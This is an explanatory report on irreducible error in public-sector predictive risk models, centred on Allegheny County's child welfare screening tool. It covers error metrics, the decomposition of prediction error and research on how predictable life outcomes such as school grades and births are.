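# Irreducible Uncertainty in Public-Sector Predictions About Families and Individuals

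## How public services predict what will happen to people

Public agencies use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will return for trial, whether a pupil will drop out, or whether a child reported to a hotline will enter foster care. Such a *predictive risk model* uses recorded facts about a person or family to estimate the chance of a later event. Agencies mostly use these models as *decision support*, meaning that an official sees the estimate and then makes the decision.

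The estimates are often wrong about the individual. Some of the error comes from models that could be improved, and some from missing or contradictory records. Statisticians call the error that would remain even with the best possible model of the same records irreducible. Insurers can tolerate it because they care about the average over thousands of policies, but a child welfare supervisor has to decide about one particular family.

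Child welfare is the main case here, but many other public services also make predictions about people. The Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey and many other US jurisdictions use for pretrial release, scores how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Wisconsin built a Dropout Early Warning System that uses attendance, discipline and test records to estimate whether a middle-school pupil will graduate on time. For several years, the Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud to choose whom to investigate.

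The idea is not new in child welfare either. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) traced computer systems for placing children back to 1986. Regression models became more common after 1995, when the federal government began paying states to build automated case-management systems, which gave researchers data to analyze. Of the 50 publications reviewed, 28 dealt with the risk of future maltreatment, 15 with where to place a child, and only two with matching children to foster parents.

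### One call to the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The county uses it only to help decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect.

Suppose a teacher calls to report that an eight-year-old boy, who has a three-year-old sister, keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener records the allegation and the names of the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else in the household. If the allegation meets the legal criteria for child protective services, the more serious category, state law requires an immediate investigation. Otherwise it is a general protective services referral, which the county may either investigate ("screen in") or dismiss ("screen out"). According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions*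 (2019), 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017 were general protective services referrals, so the county could decide whether to investigate most of the referrals it received.

The screener checks the names against the county's Data Warehouse, a system that links records from many agencies, and then generates the score with one click. Neither the screener nor the supervisor may finalize a decision before this step. Some families get no score because the county has no information about anyone involved beyond age, sex and address. About one referral in ten had no score for this reason in April 2017.

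*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes version 2 of the tool, which replaced the original in late 2018. Its score draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. A model's *features* are the recorded facts it uses as inputs. The developers began with 451 features for each child and reduced them to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weight of unhelpful features to zero. For the eight-year-old, the remaining features include how many referrals have named him in the past 90 days, how many months a parent has spent in the county jail in the last year, how old his mother was when he was born, whether Medicaid paid for the delivery, and whether the teacher called in the morning. Race is not a feature, but several features, such as criminal history, correlate with it.

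A model's *target outcome* is the event it estimates. In version 2, this is a court-ordered removal from home within two years of the referral, which stands in for serious abuse and neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this more loosely as a child "experiencing harm within two years". The original version had a second model, which estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The developers dropped it, partly because a custody dispute can produce many calls without any serious maltreatment.

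*Training* a model means giving a computer old cases whose outcomes are known and letting it adjust the weights until the estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The Allegheny developers had 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one referral. They used the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated the referral. They trained the model on 32,224 of these and held back 13,577 to test it, because a model's fit to the cases it learned from is a poor guide to how well it will predict new ones.

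Each child on the referral receives a score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank, not a percentage. Each step covers 5 percent of the child records, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent for estimated risk. The screener sees only the highest score on the referral, so if a boy gets a 9 and his sister gets a 16, the screener sees 16.

How the screener may use the score depends on a *threshold*, a score above which the tool recommends some action. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out the current rules in an April 2024 paper. If the highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software defaults to "screen in." If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen out. Our imaginary family falls under neither rule, so the screener sees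 the 16, weighs it along with what the teacher said, and makes a recommendation to the supervisor.

Supervisors can override either default, and they regularly do. Under version 1, from 2016 to 2018, they sent investigators to only 61 percent of the referrals with the highest flag, then called "mandatory screen-in", and to 31 percent of those in the low category. Investigators never see the score, so it doesn't directly influence whether the county opens a case or asks a judge to remove a child.

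### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool is used to predict an event that will happen to 50 of 1,000 families. The *base rate*, the share of all the families that will have the event, is 5 percent. The tool flags 70 percent of the families that will have the event and clears 80 percent of those that won't.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
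| Cleared | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 190 flagged families who never have the event are *false positives*. The 15 families who have the event but whom the tool did not flag are *false negatives*. *Precision*, the share of flagged families who have the event, is 35 out of 225, or 16 percent. *Recall*, the share of families with the event whom the tool flagged, is 35 out of 50, or 70 percent. People who want a single number often use *F1*, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high, and here it is 0.25.

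The tool is useful even though 84 percent of its flags are wrong. A flagged family is about three times as likely to have the event as a family picked at random, and eight times as likely as a cleared one. An agency with time to visit 225 families would reach 35 of the 50 that will have the event if it used this list, and about 11 if it chose families at random.

The tool's low precision comes mostly from the base rate. Only 50 of the 1,000 families have the event, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 950 produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 200 families had the event and the tool's 70 and 80 percent rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 47 percent. If only 5 did, which is closer to the situation for the rarest and gravest harms, precision would fall below 2 percent. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful the tool is. The tool gets 79.5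 percent of the families right, while a tool that never flagged anyone would get 95 percent right and find none of the families that have the event.

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. A higher threshold usually produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

The real figures from Allegheny look better than the made-up ones, largely because the base rate is higher. In the test data for version 2, the high-risk rule flagged about 24 percent of referrals. Between 43 and 48 percent of those had a child who entered foster care within two years (the text and the table in the methodology report differ a little). The rule flagged about 54 percent of all referrals that ended in a placement. Those numbers imply a base rate of about one in five, which is high because the test data contain only referrals that somebody had already thought worth investigating. Even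 so, more than half of the high-risk flags were for families who had no child removed within two years. Among children with the top score of 20, about 45 percent did not enter care.

Precision and recall describe a tool at one threshold. The usual measure of the whole ranking is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect ranking would give 100 percent. Version 2 reached 76 percent. The made-up tool has an AUC of 75 percent if its only two scores are "flagged" and "cleared" and ties count as half, so a tool can have an AUC in the mid-seventies and a precision of 16 percent.

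The developers of the Allegheny model first reported between 77 and 78 percent for version 1, but then found that they had split some siblings between the training and test data. This meant the model was in effect tested partly on data it had been trained on. The county's corrected figure for its placement predictions is 70 percent. For version 2, plain logistic regression reached 64 percent, while LASSO and two more elaborate methods, random forests and XGBoost, all reached about 76 percent, within about half a point of each other. The similarity of results from such different methods suggests that the limit may lie in the records or in the event itself, though three methods on one dataset can't prove it.

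A model can rank people well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Among people to whom a calibrated model gives a 20 percent chance of an event, about 20 percent experience it. Halving every estimate leaves the AUC unchanged but ruins the calibration. Calibration can also differ between groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues found a slight difference in how often flagged Black and non-Black children went on to placement, and took this as a sign that non-Black children's scores were a little too high relative to Black children's. The model ranked non-Black children slightly better, with an AUC of 77 percent, compared with 74 percent for Black children.

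The last measure, *R-squared*, comes from predicting quantities such as school grades or income, but it also works for yes-or-no events. It compares a model's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on the average, and the value can be negative on new data. Predicting 5 percent for each of the 1,000 families gives squared errors that add up to 47.5. Suppose the tool instead assigns 16 percent to each flagged family and 2 percent to each cleared one, which is about as well calibrated as two scores can be. The sum then falls only to 44.3, so R-squared is 0.07.

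The same tool has an AUC of 75 percent, a recall of 70 percent, a precision of 16 percent and an R-squared of 0.07. None of these numbers is misleading in itself, but an agency that publishes only the AUC leaves out what a flagged family would most want to know, which is how often the tool's flags are correct.

### Where US policy stands

Few US child welfare agencies have used predictive risk models so far, though Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado have. Most agencies rely on manual tools, in which a caseworker answers a fixed list of questions and adds up points. About two thirds of states use some version of one such tool, Structured Decision Making.

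The federal government wants that to change. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that oversees child welfare funding, held a roundtable on the subject in December 2025 and published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, on March 5, 2026. (A later ACF press release dates both a year earlier, apparently by mistake.) In the brief, ACF describes manual tools as slow, prone to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy". It says predictive risk models are more accurate and more consistent and take far less work, and it cites trials that suggest the models improve child safety.

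There is evidence that predictive models are more accurate than checklists. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study that compared the 7 percent of children whom a model ranked highest with an equally large group whom a checklist, Structured Decision Making, rated highest. In the model's group, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent in the other group. That is a large gap, although the lead researcher, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, also helped develop the Allegheny tool. A model can be more accurate than a checklist and still be wrong about a great many families.

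A formula gives the same score for the same records every time, which no caseworker can match. But people still make the decisions, so those may not become more consistent. Stanford University's evaluation of the Allegheny tool followed 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after its introduction, and found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent. With so few screeners, only a very large change would have shown up.

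After the brief, ACF (2026) invited applications for pilot projects in May 2026, and in August it awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on September 30, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will sort hotline calls, as Allegheny does. Others will work on foster placements, finding children a permanent home or cutting paperwork. The grantees must also train staff, set up quality checks and evaluate the results. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all ten projects concern "decision support, not decision making", and that any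 state can have the federal government pay half of certain costs of such models without waiting for another round of grants.

Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reported on December 1 that Indiana has begun a pilot to build a model that will match foster children with families, using patterns from placements that went well. The state is short of foster homes, and 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a child services office in 2025. Unlike Allegheny's model, Indiana's will estimate the chance that a placement succeeds, and staff will be able to reject any match it proposes.

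## What makes part of a prediction's error irreducible

Quite different methods reached nearly the same accuracy in Allegheny, perhaps partly because some families with similar records go on to have different outcomes.

If 100 families have matching records on every feature a model uses, the model has to give them all the same prediction, even if 20 of them have the predicted event within two years and 80 do not. With the event counted as 1 and its absence as 0, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the group's average, 0.20. Each of the 20 families then contributes an error of 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and each of the other 80 contributes 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The average error over all 100 families is 0.16.

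No model can get the error below 0.16 with these records. A better algorithm could not distinguish between the 100 identical families, and neither could one trained on a million more cases. *Irreducible error* is the error that remains when the best possible model uses a given set of features to predict a given outcome.

### How the error divides

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate irreducible error from the rest. They call people *observationally identical* if they share the same values on every feature. Write Y for the outcome, X for the features and f̂(X) for the model's prediction. Then:

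$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] \;=\; E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] \;+\; E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error on new cases. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variance of outcomes among observationally identical people, averaged over all such groups. It doesn't contain the prediction, so no change to the model can affect it. The last term is the *learning error*, the squared gap between the model's prediction and the group's true average. A model has learning error because it learned from too few cases or because it assumes the wrong shape for the relationship, such as a straight line when the true relationship is curved.

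Each family's prediction error is the sum of two differences, one between the family's outcome and the group's true average, and one between that average and the prediction. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. Within a group, the second difference is the same for every family and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. The average squared error is therefore the sum of two parts, the averages of the two squares.

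Suppose a badly trained model predicts 0.35 for our 100 families instead of 0.20. The gap is 0.15, its square is 0.0225, and the total error rises from 0.16 to 0.1825. Better training can remove the 0.0225 but not the 0.16.

Suppose the agency adds a feature, such as whether a grandparent lives nearby, that splits the 100 families into 50 of whom 10 percent have the event and 50 of whom 30 percent do. This threefold difference in risk would be useful to know, but it lowers the average error only from 0.16 to 0.15, because the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the second. Even if none of the first 50 families had the event and all 20 events fell among the other 50, the error would still be 0.12. It would reach zero only if the features exactly separated the 20 families who have the event from the 80 who don't.

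The name "irreducible error" is a little misleading, since the error went down in this example. It is fixed only as long as the features and the outcome stay the same. Lundberg and colleagues say that the only way to lower it is to change the prediction task.

The formula holds for any prediction method, including human judgment. A caseworker who reads only the records the model uses has the same irreducible error of 0.16.

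Agencies usually can't measure irreducible error by counting, as we did here, because real records seldom match exactly. With 126 features, few children in Allegheny are likely to have the same record as another child. The county also can't measure it by counting how many children with the top score never enter care. Those children have the same score but different records, and a better model of the same records might have told some of them apart, so the count mixes irreducible error with learning error.

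### Forty families whose futures were hard to predict

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families to learn where irreducible error comes from in actual lives. The families belong to the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large US cities. Researchers surveyed the families five times between the child's birth and age nine, and again at 15. Hundreds of scientists had already competed in the Fragile Families Challenge to predict several outcomes at age 15 from the families' earlier answers.

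The interviews concern one of those outcomes, the child's self-reported grade point average (GPA) in English, history, math and science, on a scale from 1 to 4. The competitors had 12,942 features for each child and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best model was not very accurate, with an R-squared of 0.19.

A team of 16 researchers then held 114 interviews with 73 respondents in 40 families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. To avoid reading too much into these outliers, they also included some children whose grades it had predicted well. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the sampling in more detail. The researchers chose the families, who lived in three cities, from the 1,591 that the Challenge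 had held back for its final test. Within each city, they divided families into thirds by predicted grades, and then always included those whose grades were furthest from the model's predictions.

Two interviewers took part in each conversation. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, while the second knew both but could ask questions only at the end. This kept the lead interviewer from steering the family toward an explanation for any gap between the two.

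The team found three sources of irreducible error. One is events that happen after the data are collected. Bella's early childhood was happy, and her parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs. After the survey at age nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began getting into fights, struggled in class and eventually dropped out.

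Charles had a much smaller upset. He attended an online school and mostly did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. During the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His GPA was 1.75, while the predicted GPA was 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement, and he went back to getting As.

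Irreducible error also comes from facts that a survey could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, which put the family at risk. But an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning, and Lola's grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enroll in a better school. Later they remodeled their basement so that Lola and her mother could move in. The survey had not measured this support network, and Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

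The remaining source of irreducible error is facts that a survey records too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and picked the lowest of four answers, "not very close." In the interview she described physical fights, being thrown out of the house and a mother who sometimes called the police on her. On this question, the model could not distinguish her from any other child who picked the same answer. Her GPA was 1.25, less than half the predicted 2.71.

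These stories may be more convincing than they should be. Almost any life contains something that would explain bad grades, but some children lose a father and keep getting As. The families also knew how things had turned out when they were interviewed. A large error for one child doesn't prove that the error was irreducible, since the winning model had learning error too. Lundberg and colleagues therefore write that these events *may* explain the surprises. The interviews are good evidence of what kinds of things models miss, but they can't show how much of the total error comes from each source, because they covered 40 families, picked largely because the model failed on them.

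The team's interviews turned up no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, which may be the most telling result. Different things mattered in each family. One boy had a wealthy out-of-state family as mentors, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness.

All three sources exist in child welfare. When a screener scores a referral, the two years the score covers have not happened yet. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person's situation can stabilize and destabilize several times, which makes it hard even to define a successful outcome. The facts are also coarse, since a count of recent referrals is the same whether three calls came from an angry ex-husband or from a pediatrician.

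Charles's case also shows that the choice of outcome affects how much error is irreducible. If the survey had averaged his grades over all of high school, one bad term would hardly have mattered. An agency that picks a narrow outcome, measured at one moment, may be adding irreducible error without noticing.

### More cases or more features

People usually respond to a poor prediction by collecting more data, which can mean more cases or more features. The two have different effects.

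More cases reduce only learning error. If an agency has seen five families with a certain record, the event rate among them is a poor estimate of the true rate. With 5,000 families it is an excellent estimate, but families with that record still differ from one another just as much.

Adding features can reduce irreducible error, as the grandparent feature did, but it tends to increase learning error. Each new feature divides the past cases into smaller groups, so the model has fewer examples from which to learn each group's average. If the agency in the 100-family example estimates each group's risk by counting outcomes among past families with the same record, the expected squared error of each estimate is the group's variance divided by the number of past families in the group.

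| Features | Irreducible error | Learning error, 100 past families | Total, 100 past families | Total, 10,000 past families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records (one group) | 0.160 | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| One useful feature added (two groups) | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Five useless yes-or-no features added (32 groups) | 0.160 | 0.051 | 0.211 | 0.161 |

The useful feature is worth adding even with only 100 past families. Adding the five useless ones leaves about three families in each group and makes the predictions considerably worse. With 10,000 past families, the useless features do almost no harm, but they still don't improve the predictions.

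Modelers avoid counting outcomes in 32 tiny groups by using methods such as LASSO, which assume that most features don't matter or that their effects add up. If the assumption is wrong, it becomes a source of learning error instead.

Lundberg and colleagues note that if each of the 12,942 features in the Challenge had only two possible values, there would be more possible records than people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, fitting the model would still require estimating 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone knows enough about how lives unfold to shorten the list much further.

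Government agencies have far more cases than any survey, so their predictions should have less learning error. Some evidence suggests that this advantage runs out. In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), competing teams used Dutch population registers covering millions of people to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people.

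Extra features of the kind agencies already hold may not help much either. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a 2026 paper on how to divide scarce help, includes a case study on identifying people at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the benefit of prediction came from one group of features, the person's past dealings with the employment agency, and the other groups added comparatively little. Interviews or questionnaires with job seekers might add more, but the data contained none.

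Lundberg and colleagues mention two kinds of prediction that may be exceptions to the general pattern. In the first, a few features contain nearly everything relevant, as when last year's value of an outcome is a good guide to this year's. In the second, the outcome is only a day or so away, which leaves little time for events such as a father's death or a boy's move to the basement. They think most predictions of interest to policymakers are of neither kind.

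### Irreducible error is not the same as chance

"Irreducible" and "random" mean different things. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is due to chance, and no further knowledge would remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to a lack of knowledge, and more or better information could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Somebody who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but can look up the word.

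Learning error is always epistemic, but irreducible error can be aleatoric, epistemic or a mixture. People knew about Hennessey's fights with her mother at the time, so the uncertainty about them was epistemic, even though no model could have extracted them from the survey. The death of Bella's father is harder to classify, because it may have been pure bad luck or a doctor might have foreseen it.

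In the worked example, adding one feature lowered the irreducible error from 0.16 to 0.15, so at least 0.01 of the original 0.16 was epistemic. We can't tell from the records how much of the remaining 0.15 is chance, because the data would look exactly the same whether each family's future were random or settled in advance by some unrecorded fact.

Many authors use "aleatoric" for what this report calls irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two overlapping groups that become perfectly separable once the model gets a second feature, and conclude that aleatoric and epistemic are not absolute notions. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached a similar view earlier, in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). They count an uncertainty as aleatory if the modeler does not foresee a way to reduce it, so the label depends partly on the modeler. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) objects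 that this lumps together the limits of a chosen model and randomness that belongs to the underlying theory.

Researchers still argue over these terms. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) review critics who doubt that the distinction is meaningful or expressive enough, and defenders who blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks. They propose deriving measures of uncertainty from the choice of model and of how to score its errors, rather than treating those measures as basic.

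An agency needs to know what specific step would reduce the uncertainty, because collecting more of the same data may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All the training cases come from one group, in which outcomes are coin flips. In a second group, a single hidden fact decides every outcome. The uncertainty about the second group is epistemic, but no number of additional cases from the first group would reduce it. One case from the second group would eliminate it by revealing the hidden fact.

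Something similar could easily happen with a hotline. Suppose a county never investigates a certain type of report and trains its model only on referrals it investigated. Ten more years of records would make the model's estimates more precise for the types the county investigates, but would provide almost no information about what it would find if it investigated the excluded type. Investigating even a modest random sample of those reports would help more.

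### Can anyone know where the limit is?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) think people are too quick to call error irreducible. They accept the arithmetic of dividing error into reducible and irreducible parts, but object to treating the two categories as fixed. In their view, much of the error classed as irreducible is there only because nobody has yet measured the right things.

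They propose a finer breakdown that divides the distance between today's prediction and what actually happens into four parts. Three are epistemic and come from using an imperfect model, measuring the outcome badly, and missing or badly measuring features. The fourth is aleatoric, the error that would remain even with a perfect set of features, perfectly measured, and the true function that connects them to the outcome. On this view, Lola and Hennessey are examples of reducible error, since better questions would have captured the neighbor and the fights.

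Yan and Rahal draw a stronger conclusion from this, that the limit to prediction is unknowable. Researchers can easily measure a model's accuracy, but they can't tell whether the remaining error comes from chance or ignorance. They also can't say what data future scientists will be able to collect. Yan and Rahal point out that until recently, hardly anyone thought it was viable to measure epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). They worry that calling lives unpredictable could discourage useful policies, because officials might conclude that predictions will never improve and stop trying to prevent bad outcomes.

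Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a task, so they would agree that better features can reduce it. But they expect low predictability to be the norm for life outcomes predicted from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal say that newer data and methods are beginning to allow high accuracy. The evidence for that claim is mixed. Yan and Rahal cite, among other works, a Danish model that predicts deaths from detailed labor and health records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts its accuracy at about 78 percent, which is better than simpler models but far from certainty.

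Yan and Rahal are largely right on the logical point, though. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reaches a similar conclusion by setting out what is needed to show that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, that the best model tried comes close to the best possible one. Researchers must also rule out missing features and a badly defined outcome as causes of the poor results. The Fragile Families Challenge drew 160 submissions, which gave it plenty of variety. But it had only 4,242 families for its 12,942 features, and the interviews revealed facts missing from the survey. Its results therefore support the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor.

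"Unknowable" still goes too far in some cases, because we often know that improvements are possible, as with Hennessey's four-option question. This contradicts Yan and Rahal's view as summarized by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where they work: "we can never know if improvements are possible, unless predictions are already perfect". It is hard to establish that improvement is impossible, though knowledge from outside the data can help. Sivak and colleagues used findings from reproductive medicine to simulate how far chance in conception and pregnancy limits the prediction of births. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a family comes to lose a child to foster care.

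Sivak and colleagues also give the best reply to the objection. They concede that some of what they treated as chance may be ignorance, because genes and environment affect fertility. But to remove that ignorance, a forecaster would need data on biological factors in each menstrual cycle and on events inside single cells, which will probably never be available. They call this uncertainty "likely irreducible in practice." Yan, Rahal and Salganik (the senior author of the interview study) are among the paper's many co-authors, so the two camps may disagree less than they seem to.

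The reply is even stronger for public agencies, because some of the facts they need do not exist yet. No database held a record of the death of Bella's father when she was nine. Yan and Rahal themselves note that events further away are harder to predict. An agency could update its score as new facts come in, but a screener has to decide about a call the day it arrives. A shorter prediction window would allow fewer unexpected events, but it would also ignore harm that comes later.

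Other facts exist, but an agency could not acceptably collect them. A model can use a feature only if it is recorded for thousands of past families as well as the one being screened. Even if a caseworker found out about Lola's neighbor, the county would still have to record who gets each child ready for school, and how often each child fights with their mother, in all those households, including many where nothing was ever wrong. The organizers of the Dutch project left out medical treatments, prescriptions and health care costs as too sensitive, even though they planned to use the data for pseudonymous research and not for decisions about anyone. Yan and Rahal agree that collecting more detailed information raises questions of privacy and ethics.

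An agency that adopts a model therefore can't honestly tell a family that their future is unpredictable in principle. It also can't treat an error as solved because someone might one day measure the missing fact. It has to judge the model's score by what the county knows at the time of the call.

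## How well life outcomes have been predicted so far

One weak model is poor evidence that an outcome is hard to predict, because someone else might build a better one. The most informative measurements come from studies in which researchers tried many methods on the same data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, teams predicted six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and a caregiver's layoff. The best model for grades had an R-squared of 0.19, which means its mean squared error was 19 percent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. The square root of the remaining 0.81 is 0.9, so its typical error was only about 10 percent smaller.

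Six outcomes are too few to show whether this is normal. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes. They also point out that the best Challenge entries only modestly beat a linear regression with four variables picked by an expert.

### 484 outcomes from one survey

The 484 outcomes include most of the survey's age-15 measures that would be sensible to predict. Some might matter to an agency, such as household income or suspension from school. Others are included only because the survey recorded them, such as how many school days a week the child eats breakfast and whether the interviewer found the home dark inside.

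Cantrell and colleagues gave their models more than 15,000 features from the child's birth to age nine. Their software combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of choosing features and 17 types of model, and tried each type with up to 64 settings. This produced up to 15,160 models per outcome.

With so many models and only 2,121 families, some models will look good by luck. Choosing the best model and reporting its score on the same data would exaggerate how well it works. To avoid this, Cantrell and colleagues divided the families into five parts. They used four parts to train the models and choose the best one, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They are saving the data on another 2,121 families for a final check.

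The median R-squared was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5 percent smaller than from predicting the average for everyone. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than this baseline.

Some outcomes were much more predictable. Eight of the top ten were measures of the child's body, such as height, weight and skin color. The other two were whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63) and household income (0.53).

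Even where accuracy was high, the elaborate methods usually contributed little to it. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression that used only the feature most closely associated with the outcome. They call the difference in R-squared *skill*, a term from weather forecasting, where forecasts are compared with the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Median skill was 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth.

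For household income, one feature predicted as well as the winning model, with an R-squared of 0.53. That feature was probably the family's income in an earlier survey, which would make this one of the exceptions Lundberg and colleagues allow for, where an outcome's past value predicts its next value well. For height, two features, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, matched the winning model's R-squared of 0.62. The winning model had at first looked like a success for machine learning because the researchers had compared it with the child's sex alone, which reached only 0.33, before they added the height percentile.

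The median R-squared of 0.03 probably understates how predictable life is for a public agency's purposes, because it includes outcomes, such as eating breakfast, that few agencies need to forecast. Predictions of whether the child had Medicaid or other public insurance reached an R-squared of 0.43, and predictions of whether the household had received food stamps in the past year reached 0.32. In both cases, the winning model beat the single feature by 0.08, which is far more than usual. These conditions tend to last, though, whereas a child's removal from home is an event that most families never experience.

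The automated procedure may also have discarded features that matter only in combination with others, because it kept at most 50 features for each model and ranked them one at a time by how closely they were associated with the outcome. Somebody who worked on a single outcome for months might do better, but probably not by much, because the procedure's results were close to those of the Challenge winners on the five outcomes that the two studies share.

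Composite outcomes were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, since random quirks in individual answers tend to cancel out in an average. Outcomes about only a parent had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about only the child. But predictability varied so much within each category that an agency couldn't tell from the category alone how well it could predict a particular outcome.

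### Who will have a child within three years?

That survey covers only a few thousand families. The Dutch births challenge, which Sivak and colleagues organized, tested whether far more data would help. In it, 147 researchers used information from 2020 or earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. First, 41 teams worked with a survey that asked people about their health, relationships, values and plans. Then 12 teams used the population registers, which go back to 1995 and cover income, education, jobs, housing and family ties.

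| | Survey | Population registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best register model predicted that about 175 would. Of those, 96 did, and the model missed the other 54 people who had a child.

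The scores in the table are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the share of births in the registers, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. When they compared the two models on the same people, the register model had larger squared errors. So the model trained on a survey of under a thousand people predicted births at least as well as the model trained on 25 years of official records on millions.

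The main reason is that the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A regression using only these answers reached an F1 of 0.64, and 62 percent of the submitted models failed to beat it. When the organizers retrained two of the models without these answers, accuracy fell substantially because the rest of the survey could not make up for them.

Sivak and colleagues also report that the best models scored three times as high as a simple baseline that used age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. This comparison overstates the progress because the baseline flags only people whose estimated chance of having a child is above 50 percent, and few people reach that when just 15 percent have one. Its F1 on the register data was 0.19, while flagging everyone would have scored 0.26. Several of the teams, by contrast, had tuned their thresholds to maximize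 F1.

The millions of extra cases in the registers improved predictions, but most of the gain came from about the first 100,000 people. When Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 dropped from 0.59 to 0.50. For the survey, the organizers used the registers to look up missing outcomes, which expanded the training data from 987 people to 1,688. The gains became small after about 1,000 people.

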